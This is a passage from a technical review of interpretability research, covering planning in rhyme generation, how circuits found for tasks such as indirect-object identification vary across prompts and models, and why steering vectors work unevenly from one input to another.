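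A label does not show that the model uses the features, so Patel and colleagues also intervened on the groups. Setting the features to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it. Both effects appeared whether the model had originally answered the question correctly or not, which suggests that the intermediate step is often present even when the model fails to complete the second step.

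The claim about two-step recall has therefore held up. Evidence for it now comes from many questions and three quite different models, although the questions all have nearly the same form. The later work also doesn't establish how much the model depends on the intermediate step in each case, since a direct route may contribute more to the answer on some questions than on others.

### Rhymes in other models

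The rhyming study has had a more mixed reception. It contains three claims that could be true separately: that the model represents a rhyme before it starts the line, that it does so at the line break, and that it chooses earlier words to lead up to the rhyme. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call the first forward planning and the third backward planning, and they say a model plans only if it does both. Ameisen also worked on the Haiku study, so their work is not a fully independent check.

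They began with a much simpler case in five Qwen-3 models, which range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" only if it is about to write "accountant". The largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Setting features for the planned noun to zero made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had failed. Multiplying random features did not help. The models seem to plan here, but only about a word ahead.

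Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines of couplets. At the end of each first line, they multiplied the features for its rhyme by −3 and added features from a couplet with a different rhyme at seven times their normal strength. In the larger models, about 40% of the second lines then ended with the new rhyme. This effect is substantial, since even the largest model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without any edit.

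Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found a similar effect in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They built steering vectors by contrasting lines that had different rhymes, then added a vector at a single token. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In most models, it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the right one. Forward planning, at least in the sense that changing an early activation changes a later rhyme, has therefore been found in many models besides Haiku.

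The result at the line break was much less general. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) used activation patching to test Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line worked in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, while patching the line break became effective. At its best layer, the line-break patch produced the other rhyme 63% of the time. In every other model tested, the line-break patch had almost no effect, and the models relied on the rhyme word itself.

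Ma and Rui could nevertheless read information about the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest model of each family, but in most models changing that information made no difference. If they had stopped at decoding, they might have concluded that all these large models plan at the line break.

Their main patching results come from five pairs of prompts, with twenty samples for each pair at each layer. They sensibly calculated uncertainty across pairs rather than individual samples. For Gemma-3-27B, this gave a 95% interval of 48% to 78%, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Five pairs are few, but the contrast between models is large and agrees with Maar and colleagues' results. The claim about the line break now covers only Haiku and a small number of Gemma models.

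Researchers still dispute whether models choose earlier words to suit the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen took second lines that the model had written with and without steering toward a new rhyme, and removed the last word of each. They then had the model finish each line while steering it toward the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the words written under steering apparently did little to prepare for it. They concluded that the Qwen models plan rhymes forward but show little backward planning. Some circuits in the largest model contained features for a specific coming word, often in short phrases such as "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets.

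Maar and colleagues used a different test and found backward planning in all their models. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word without steering. The new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance, even though the word it was supposed to rhyme with was gone. When the second line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme, the new last word fit that rhyme about as often as it fit the original rhyme in unsteered lines.

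This test looks more sensitive, because only the words of the line can supply the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen steered the model while it finished the line, which may have masked a smaller contribution from the words. But the test used by Maar and colleagues could detect something other than planning. Their vectors come from lines ending in words such as "night" and "light", so they may carry those words' meanings as well as their sound. A vector that makes a line more about darkness would also make "night" a likely ending, even if the model had not chosen the rhyme in advance.

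In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B the poem task on which Haiku had appeared to plan, and concluded that Gemma improvised. On programming problems, it switched between planning and improvising, even from one token to the next. The researchers conclude that planning "is not universal", while Maar and colleagues call it "a universal mechanism". The disagreement is partly about what counts as planning, because a small effect of steering on earlier words meets one definition more easily than the other.

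These later results are strong evidence against treating the rabbit couplet as an example of how language models in general write rhymes. They don't refute what Lindsey and colleagues found in the couplet, because a claim about one prompt in Haiku can be true even if Gemma and Qwen behave differently.

### Searching a thousand graphs

Automated annotation also lets researchers look for new mechanisms without choosing each prompt by hand. A researcher may need one or two hours to interpret a single graph, whereas the system built by Patel and colleagues costs between a few cents and about 60 cents per graph, depending on the graph's size. They ran it on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, after excluding those with an obvious or uninformative next word. A second language model rated how interesting the annotated graphs were, and the researchers examined the ten it ranked most promising.

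The researchers considered two of the ten interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B completed "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features related to rivers were active, although the passage had not mentioned water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The model may have been anticipating the river when it wrote "Fork", but this explanation still needs to be tested by intervention.

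Finding two interesting graphs out of a thousand does not show that such mechanisms occur on 0.2% of passages, because nobody examined the other 990 by hand and the model that rated them may have missed many good examples. To estimate a rate, the researchers would have to check a random sample of all the graphs, including those with low ratings.

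## Circuits traced again on many prompts

The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small has become a standard test case for circuit-finding methods. Unlike an attribution graph, it came from many sentences, though they all fitted a small set of templates. Researchers have since traced circuits for this task and others many times, mostly with automatic methods. Their results have weakened the assumption, which underlies much of the earlier work, that a model performs each task with one circuit.

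### The indirect-object circuit on new sentences

Wang and colleagues' explanation of the circuit amounts to a three-step rule: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. The rule gives no answer when both names occur twice. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) created such sentences by inserting "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and the gift. In another version, they mentioned Mary three times.

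The model's average logit difference in favour of the right name fell from 3.48 on the original sentences to 2.12 with two mentions of the recipient and 1.23 with three. The circuit's logit difference hardly changed, at 3.12, 2.72 and 3.17. Its faithfulness, the circuit's value divided by the model's, therefore rose from 0.90 to 1.29 and then 2.59, which means that on the sentences with extra mentions the circuit did the task much better than the model it was supposed to explain.

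The cause was the test itself, which replaces everything outside the circuit with averages. The heads that detect repetition receive input only from the second mention of the giver. In the original sentences no other name is repeated, so nothing is lost. In the new sentences "Mary" is also repeated, but the averaging prevents these heads from detecting it, and the circuit suppresses "John" as before. In the full model, one of the heads that steer attention away from repeated names divides its attention between the two names.

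Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered sentences. These contained every component of the original circuit and added connections from the extra mentions of the recipient, with edge overlaps of 92% and 85%. They concluded that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. This is fair for the components, which the model does seem to reuse, but it overstates how well the circuit explains the model's behavior, because neither the three-step rule nor the original set of connections predicts what the model does on sentences only three words longer.

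### One circuit from an average

Automatic methods usually work with edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another component's input. On each prompt, they give every edge an attribution score, an estimate of how much patching that edge would change the model's output. They then average each edge's scores over the dataset and rank the edges by the size of the average. The circuit consists of the highest-ranked edges, usually just enough to reach a faithfulness of about 0.8.

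Averaging edge scores across prompts can mislead in two ways. Suppose one edge scores 0.9 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0.4 on every prompt. The first has the higher average, 0.45, and enters the circuit first, even though it does nothing on half the prompts. Positive and negative scores can also cancel. An edge that scores 0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the rest averages 0 and is left out, even though it matters on all of them.

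Rai and colleagues gave an extreme example of this by deliberately mixing two tasks. One was addition, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which a prompt lists the contents of several boxes ("The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C") and the model has to say what one of them contains. For each task, they traced a circuit containing 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit had 0.60 on boxes but only 0.12 on addition, so the model evidently handles the two tasks differently.

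When the researchers traced a single circuit on an equal mixture of both kinds of prompt, its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high on each task as that of the circuit made for that task. Of its edges, 28% belonged to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the box circuit and 2% to neither. The procedure had put two mechanisms into one circuit, and this could not be detected from the faithfulness scores. The researchers knew they had mixed two tasks, but someone who collects prompts for what looks like a single task would not know if the model treated them in two different ways.

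### Interpreting edge overlap

If a model has one circuit per task, circuits traced on different prompts for that task should contain mostly the same edges. Researchers usually measure this with the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edge in common. Two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges that share 96 have an index of 96 / (1,158 + 1,289 − 96), or 0.041.

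Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) report these numbers in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They found one circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. Each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence, even with all the other edges set to zero. Two random sets of edges of these sizes would have an index of about 0.02, so the circuits overlap little more than they would by chance.

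Chen and colleagues conclude that the model supports the task through many different mechanisms in normal operation, but their evidence does not establish this. A search that rewards any working set of edges may find one that works in isolation but contributes little when the whole model is running. They even found a circuit of only three edges. Méloux and colleagues had already shown in tiny networks that many circuits can fit the same behaviour. The experiment does show that low overlap is not enough to conclude that a model handles two kinds of prompt differently, since overlap was low even between prompts of the same kind.

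Overlap also depends on the scoring method and the unit of analysis. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) traced circuits for six tasks in five models, using attention heads and whole multilayer perceptrons as the units. Two scoring methods applied to the same task produced circuits with an average Jaccard index of 0.23. Circuits that one of these methods produced for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

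High overlap can be uninformative too. Li and Subramani traced a separate circuit for each prompt and collected the components that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits. With the same scoring method, these components made up a median of 88.6% of a prompt's circuit. This is weak evidence of a common mechanism for the task, because ablating the components collected for a different task reduced accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points. The circuits consisted largely of the same perceptrons whatever the task. When the researchers used individual neurons as the units, the circuits became specific to their tasks, but the recurring neurons made up only 3.9% of a prompt's circuit.

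An overlap figure therefore needs a baseline. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports several for models that rate text. On one task in Qwen2.5-7B, circuits traced on two halves of the same data overlapped by 65–70%, while random sets of edges overlapped by less than 5%. When the instructions were reworded, the overlap was 74.9%, so the new wording changed the circuit no more than a new sample of data would have. Renaming the labels of the input fields lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 25 points across the cases tested. In the worst case, overlap fell to about the level found between different tasks.

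### Circuits that follow the template

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates three kinds of variation. Resampling variance is the change in a circuit when the researcher draws new prompts of the same kind. Rephrasing variance is the change when the researcher rewords the prompts. Sample-wise variance is the difference in a fixed circuit's faithfulness from one prompt to the next, which can be large.

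Resampling variance comes partly from the scoring method. A widely used method moves the input in small steps from the altered prompt to the original one and measures the gradient, the output's sensitivity to an activation, at each step. It then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation. Suppose an activation rises by 3 in the first step, when the gradient is 1, and by 1 in the second, when the gradient is 0. The score is 4 × 0.5 = 2, although the activation changed the output by 3. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each gradient by the change in its own step, which gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. With their method, circuits traced on different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped about as much as with the widely used method, and often more.

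Even with better scoring, circuits still changed when prompts were rephrased. In the subject-verb agreement task, a model reads a phrase such as "The books on the table" and has to prefer a plural verb. Wu and colleagues traced a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 phrases from several templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits also differed by template on the indirect-object task and a number-comparison task, and in the model Pythia-160M.

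Wu and colleagues suspect that nobody can find a complete circuit for a task, because a task can be worded in an unlimited number of ways. They also patched edges that they had identified on one phrase as encouraging plural verbs, but on another phrase the patch encouraged singular verbs instead.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, reached a similar result without patching. Their method starts with the heads that directly affect the answer, identifies which earlier components caused each head to attend where it did, and then repeats this step for those components. They traced indirect-object sentences with fifteen wordings, each in two versions, one with the giver first and one with the recipient first, and grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by the order of the names, and wording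 made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that followed the wording.

The method also shows what information passes along each edge. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the recipient is the second name of the pair. Four heads in GPT-2 small mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automatic labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair", and a later head uses this signal to find and copy the name. When the recipient comes first, that signal would pick out the wrong person, and the same copying head receives quite different signals about repetition and sentence structure. Comparing components alone would have shown that both kinds of sentence use this head, but not that it receives different information in each. The result fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the position of the repeated name matters more than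 the name itself.

The labels are less well supported than the grouping. One language model wrote them and another judged them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a label that passed a statistical test. Franco and colleagues also traced only sentences that the model got right. More importantly, both studies mainly compare the make-up of circuits, and neither systematically runs the circuit from one template on sentences from another.

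### Testing a circuit on another variant

Rai and colleagues ran that test. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the type of object while keeping the task the same. The indirect-object variants included passive sentences, sentences with three people, and sentences about "Person X" and "Person Y". For each variant, they traced a circuit on 600 prompts, then measured its faithfulness on 200 held-out prompts from the same variant and 200 from another. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored lower on the other variant's prompts than that variant's own circuit did, by more than sampling error could explain.

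They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs both circuits transferred, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Transfer varies so much between tasks that a single rate means little. In sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated list, every circuit worked on every variant. On the indirect-object task, circuits transferred in both directions in only 3 of 21 pairs.

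One-way transfer is hard to interpret, even when the failure in the other direction is large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit traced on prompts about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the last box. The model might use one mechanism for both variants but need some extra components for the harder one, which the circuit from the easier variant would lack. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their strongest evidence of different mechanisms. These pairs come from two tasks, and at least one occurs in each of the three models.

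They also tried to find such differences without knowing the variants in advance, by grouping prompts with similar attribution scores before averaging. In all seven of these pairs, the method put most prompts from the two variants into separate groups. In four of the seven, the groups' circuits also worked on clearly different variants, compared with two for random groupings. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. It may be useful for finding large differences, but it can't show that a dataset contains only one mechanism.

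### Different edges that do the same job

Makou and colleagues kept the form of the prompt fixed and varied how common its words were. In their main task, copying, each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again, and the model should continue with the target. They chose words from four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. With three independent samples per condition and five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they obtained 75 circuits.

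Most of the difference between circuits from different frequency bands was unrelated to word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.366, compared with 0.385 for two circuits traced on separate samples from the same band. The gap between same-band and different-band overlap was statistically reliable in all five models but never exceeded 0.032.

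To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found only in one band's circuit. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by an average of 73.3 points on the other conditions. Edges that looked specific to rare words were almost as useful for common ones. In the smallest model, the gain on the other conditions was 81% of the gain on the original band, and in the other four models it was at least 93%.

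They also intervened in the full model, without using any circuit, by replacing activations at the last position with those from a prompt whose words came from another band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts used the same band.

The search procedure probably explains why the edges differ. It removes edges one at a time and leaves an edge out if the output barely changes. When two routes carry the same information, the search can remove either one but not both, and small differences between samples may determine which one remains.

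To check whether the experiment found no specialization only because it was insensitive, the researchers trained ten small transformers to follow two rules, with the first token of the prompt indicating which one applied. One rule was to copy from the prompt, and the other was to answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules, and separate ablations confirmed that six of these used different groups of components for the two rules. The researchers then ran the same circuit analysis on these six. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79 and worked on each other's data, while circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The analysis can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are as distinct as these, though mechanisms in a large pretrained model may be harder to separate.

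The test could also have missed very small effects. To have an 80% chance of being detected, an advantage on a circuit's own band had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Makou and colleagues found advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points but attribute them to the ablation method, because the advantages disappeared when the removed edges were set to zero. That evidence is rather weak, since setting edges to zero also reduced the three larger models' performance to near chance. The analysis also treats an edge as the same wherever it acts in the prompt, so it would miss differences between bands that use the same edge at different positions. Still, any specialization it missed at the level of whole edges would have to be slight.

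### Do the findings conflict?

Wu, Franco, Rai and their colleagues report that circuits depend on the form of the prompt, while Makou and colleagues report one mechanism behind many circuits. Both findings can be right. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves every position and relation in the prompt unchanged, so the same procedure still gives the right answer. But a new template can change which cues are available. For example, "take the second name" stops working when the recipient moves from second place to first.

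The task may matter as much as the type of change. Rai and colleagues' sequence-completion task is close to Makou and colleagues' copying task, and its circuits transferred in all nine pairs even though the variants required the model to match patterns of different lengths. Makou and colleagues also changed the form of the prompt by removing the ten distractors. In Pythia-160M, circuits traced on either version kept an average of 97% of their accuracy when tested on the other. These models may copy in only one way, whereas GPT-2 small can use several cues to find an indirect object.

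Subject-verb agreement offers the closest comparison. Makou and colleagues repeated their study on this task, using one template and words of different frequency, and the specific edges transferred at 94–99%. Wu and colleagues varied the template and found almost no overlap between the circuits from two groups of templates. These results are not directly comparable, because the first study reports transfer and the second reports mainly overlap. Running each group's circuits on the other group's phrases would show whether there are really two mechanisms.

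The results from the two transfer studies show how poor a guide overlap is:

| Circuits compared | Average or median Jaccard index | Performance on the other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rai and colleagues, pairs that transfer both ways | 0.54 | Both circuits work |
| Rai and colleagues, pairs that transfer one way | 0.55 | One circuit works |
| Rai and colleagues, pairs that do not transfer | 0.45 | Neither circuit works |
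| Makou and colleagues, different word frequencies, largest model | 0.37 | 86% accuracy, compared with 88% on its own condition |
| Makou and colleagues, two trained rules | 0.21 | 58% accuracy, compared with nearly 100% on its own condition |

The pairs that failed in both directions shared more of their edges than the almost interchangeable copying circuits did. The studies used different models and search methods, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but even within Rai and colleagues' study, overlap could not distinguish one-way from two-way transfer. Running the circuit on the other condition directly measures whether the remaining edges matter, which the number of shared edges cannot show.

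A large circuit passes a transfer test more easily because it includes more of the model. In Makou and colleagues' largest model, circuits for rarer words contained more edges and scored 92% on common words, while circuits for common words scored only 72% on rarer ones, even though the researchers found no difference in mechanism. A circuit that combines two mechanisms, like the one for addition and boxes, will also pass on both tasks. Successful transfer is therefore most convincing when the circuit is small, and failed transfer when it occurs in both directions.

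The result also depends on which edges the researcher leaves switched on. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. When Makou and colleagues did this with the edges common to all conditions, the largest model's accuracy was 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only those edges. Such a lenient test would make almost any circuit appear to transfer.

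### Circuits and the model's errors

Even within one template, a circuit can match the model closely on one sentence and badly on another. Wu and colleagues think this sample-wise variance is largely benign, because much of it comes from dividing by a small number. They measure how far a circuit is from the model with

U = |1 − Q(circuit) / Q(model)|

where Q is the change in the preference for the right answer when the altered prompt is replaced by the original. Suppose the model's preference changes by 0.01 on one sentence and the circuit's by 0.21. The difference is 0.2 and U is 20. On another sentence the changes are 0.8 for the model and 0.4 for the circuit. The circuit is now off by twice as much, but U is only 0.5.

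Their data fit this explanation. The extreme values occurred mainly on sentences where the model's own response was weak, and the plain difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those sentences. Tracing a separate circuit for each sentence did not remove the fluctuation, so averaging over sentences was not its main cause.

This accounts for the alarming ratios. Weak preferences also matter because, when the model barely prefers one answer, a small omission from the circuit can change the answer. The model's preference is often this weak when it makes a mistake. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce those mistakes. They counted how often a circuit chose the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong.

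On the indirect-object task, they tested Wang and colleagues' circuit and three kinds of circuit found automatically, replacing activations outside each circuit with averages. The circuits agreed with GPT-2 small on 97.3–99.5% of the sentences it got right but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. Wang and colleagues' circuit had a high faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce about half. The circuits did worse because they usually gave the right name where the model gave the wrong one, much as Wang and colleagues' circuit did when Nainani and colleagues mentioned Mary again in the prompt.

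This barely affects an overall score because errors are rare. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test sets, the model made 225 errors in 26,000 sentences. A circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model more than 99% of the time without reproducing any of its errors.

The rarity of errors does not fully explain why circuits match a model's right answers more often than its wrong ones. On a set of difficult science questions, 38% of the examples used to find a circuit in a Gemma model were errors, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the model's right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Part of the gap comes from how undecided the model is. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers on which a Llama model was equally undecided, its circuit did no better on the right ones. But on the indirect-object task, a gap remained after this adjustment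 for every circuit they tested.

The results also varied with the ablation method and the task. Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduced more of the model's errors (40.6%) but fewer of its correct answers (91.2%) when activations were replaced with those from a sentence about three different people instead of with averages. On a task of completing code documentation, one automatically found circuit matched the model's errors slightly more often than its correct answers.

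Giving errors half the total weight during an automatic search also helped only partly. The share of errors reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Zhang and colleagues had more success by adding to Wang and colleagues' circuit. They searched for attention heads that the circuit had left out at particular positions and restored 63 head-position combinations. On the 26,000 test sentences not used in the search, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Similar random additions had much less effect. In one sentence, the restored heads changed the circuit's answer from "Sara" to "Courtney", the wrong name that the full model had chosen. The original circuit scored well on average without these heads, but GPT-2 small's answer seems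 to depend on them in most of the sentences it gets wrong.

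## Steering effects measured input by input

Averages can hide even more about steering than about circuits, since a vector that works on average may shift the model's behavior the wrong way on a large minority of inputs. Researchers can easily check for this by applying the same vector to hundreds of inputs and measuring its effect on each.

### From paired examples to a slope

Most research on this question uses contrastive activation addition, which builds a steering vector from pairs of examples. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrates it with a question about short-sighted choices. The model can have (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars right now. The researcher runs the model on the question followed by "B", the short-sighted answer, and again on the question followed by "A". She records the activation at the answer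 letter in one layer each time and subtracts the "A" activation from the "B" activation. The steering vector is the average of these differences over N questions:

v = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour, yᵢ⁻ is the other answer, and a is the recorded activation.

To test the vector, she gives the model new questions without answers and adds αv to the activation at the last token. The behaviour score m is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other one. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured m at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the slope of this line steerability. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, the slope is

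s = Σ α·m(α) / Σ α²

and the denominator is 7.

Suppose an input has a score of −1 without steering and a slope of +3. At strength 1 its score is about +2, so the model switches to the intended answer. On inputs with a negative slope, which Tan and colleagues call anti-steerable, the vector makes the behaviour less likely but may not change the answer. If an input starts at +6 with a slope of −2, the model still gives the intended answer at strength 1, though by a smaller margin.

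A researcher can fit the line to one input's scores or to the average scores of a whole dataset. Since the slope is a weighted sum of the scores, the dataset's slope is the average of its inputs' slopes, and it doesn't show how much those slopes differ.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues were the first to examine these differences systematically. They steered two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, on 40 datasets, most of which test for a personality trait, an opinion or a risky inclination. In every dataset the slopes varied widely, and some were negative. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on nearly half of the inputs. The slopes were concentrated around one value in some datasets and formed two separate clusters in others, including the one on short-sighted choices. In some cases, one of the two clusters was below zero.

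An average slope can hide reversals. In an invented example, six of ten inputs have a slope of +3 and four have a slope of −2. The average is (6 × 3 − 4 × 2) / 10 = +1, so the vector seems to work, but it moves 40% of the inputs the wrong way and no input has a slope near +1. The average would be the same if all ten inputs had a slope of +1, with no reversals.

Suppose a paper shows the effect on just one of the ten inputs. If the researcher picked it at random, readers have a 60% chance of seeing a strong success and a 40% chance of seeing a clear failure. Both measurements would be accurate, but readers would draw opposite conclusions. If the researcher picked an input because steering worked on it, readers would see +3 no matter how many other inputs showed the reverse effect. Even three inputs drawn at random would all be successes one time in six.

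The slopes in this example have a variance of 6 across inputs (τ² in the terms used for N-of-1 trials), so even an exact measurement of the slope for the showcased input is a poor predictor of the slope for the next one.

Researchers still classify behaviours by averages. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of personality traits, counts a trait as steerable if its score starts below 70 on a 100-point scale, steering raises the score by at least 10 points on average over prompts and layers, and the score tends to rise with steering strength in at least one layer. A vector that raised the score by 30 points on 60% of prompts and lowered it by 20 on the rest would just reach the 10-point threshold.

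### Answer letters and the word "Yes"

Some of the variation comes from the format of the questions. In many of these datasets the two options are "Yes" and "No", each labelled "A" or "B". Tan and colleagues balanced the training examples so that the behaviour matched "A" as often as "B", and "Yes" as often as "No". This should have kept the vector from favouring a letter or a word.

The models were nevertheless easier to steer toward some letters and words than others. Steering tended to work better when the intended answer was "Yes". The easier letter was "B" in a dataset about accepting changes to the model's goals and "A" in one about the model's awareness of itself. Models are also known to prefer one answer position before any steering, but correcting for that would not remove this bias, which is in how far steering moves the preference.

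The invented slopes could arise if the vector both affects the behaviour and promotes the word "Yes". Let t be its effect on the behaviour and w its effect in favour of "Yes". The slope is t + w when "Yes" is the intended answer and t − w when "No" is. Slopes of +3 and −2 then imply that t is 0.5 and w is 2.5, so the vector would mostly be promoting the word. Having six "Yes" inputs and only four "No" inputs would also raise the average effect from 0.5, the average for a balanced set, to +1.

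In some of the real datasets, the answer letter and the wording explained much of the variation between inputs, but in others most of it remained unexplained. Someone who has steered successfully on only one question can at least swap its answer letters and steer again. If the effect reverses, the vector was probably acting on the letter.

### Changing the instructions

Tan and colleagues also tested vectors on prompts with added instructions. For a dataset about whether the model thinks it is being watched, they added "You believe you are being watched by humans" or its opposite. They put this instruction in either the user's message or the system prompt, which holds standing instructions for the model. They took the vectors from prompts without the added instruction in some tests and from prompts with a conflicting one in others.

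Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompts were generally also easy to steer under the changed prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The effects were weaker on average under the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen, and for several behaviours the vector transferred badly. Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient because people usually want steering to produce behaviour the model does not already show.

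These correlations compare whole datasets, so they don't show whether the same inputs respond under both prompts. A vector could have the same average effect under both prompts while steering a different 40% of inputs the wrong way under each.

### Predicting which vectors are reliable

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether better training examples would produce more reliable vectors, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets. They built vectors from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. All seven types had a positive average effect, and none was clearly the best. About a third of the test inputs still moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. They compared each input at strength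 1 with the same input unsteered, so their figures are not exactly equivalent to negative slopes.

Braun's thesis also compares the seven types of vector on individual inputs. The vectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets, with many correlations above 0.8, but their effects on individual inputs were much less correlated, and for some pairs of prompt types the correlation was negative. Whether a particular input moves the wrong way therefore depends partly on how the researcher built the vector. A list of inputs that resist one vector may be of little use for another vector aimed at the same behaviour.

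The thesis also identifies two geometric properties of the training activations that predict reliability. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the differences averaged to make it. For example, the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5, but their average is (3, 0), with length 3, because their second components cancel. Each difference has a cosine of 0.6 with that average. If most of the differences cancel like this, the average direction may represent few of the examples well.

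The other property is how well the steering direction separates activations for the two kinds of answer. Braun projects the activations onto the line through their two means and calculates

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √((σ²⁺ + σ²⁻) / 2)

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the means of the projections and σ²⁺ and σ²⁻ are their variances. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With standard deviations of 2, d′ falls to 1 and they overlap heavily.

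Datasets with higher directional agreement or higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer reversals. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction represents the behaviour well. This is plausible, but in the same thesis, adding instructions to the training prompts did not clearly make the vectors more reliable, even though the differences agreed more closely and ten pairs were often enough to settle the vector's direction. High agreement may therefore indicate that a behaviour is easy to steer, but rewriting the examples to increase agreement may not make steering more reliable.

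Both properties describe a dataset as a whole, so a researcher cannot use them to tell which inputs will move the wrong way. More training data would not solve this either. For most datasets, the vector computed from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs, so a researcher can know the average direction very precisely while individual inputs still respond differently to it.

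### Traits and tasks in written answers

People mostly want to steer written text, although multiple-choice questions are easy to score. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built steering vectors for 36 writing styles in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each style, they chose the layer and strength that worked best while keeping the text coherent. Another language model rated the results.

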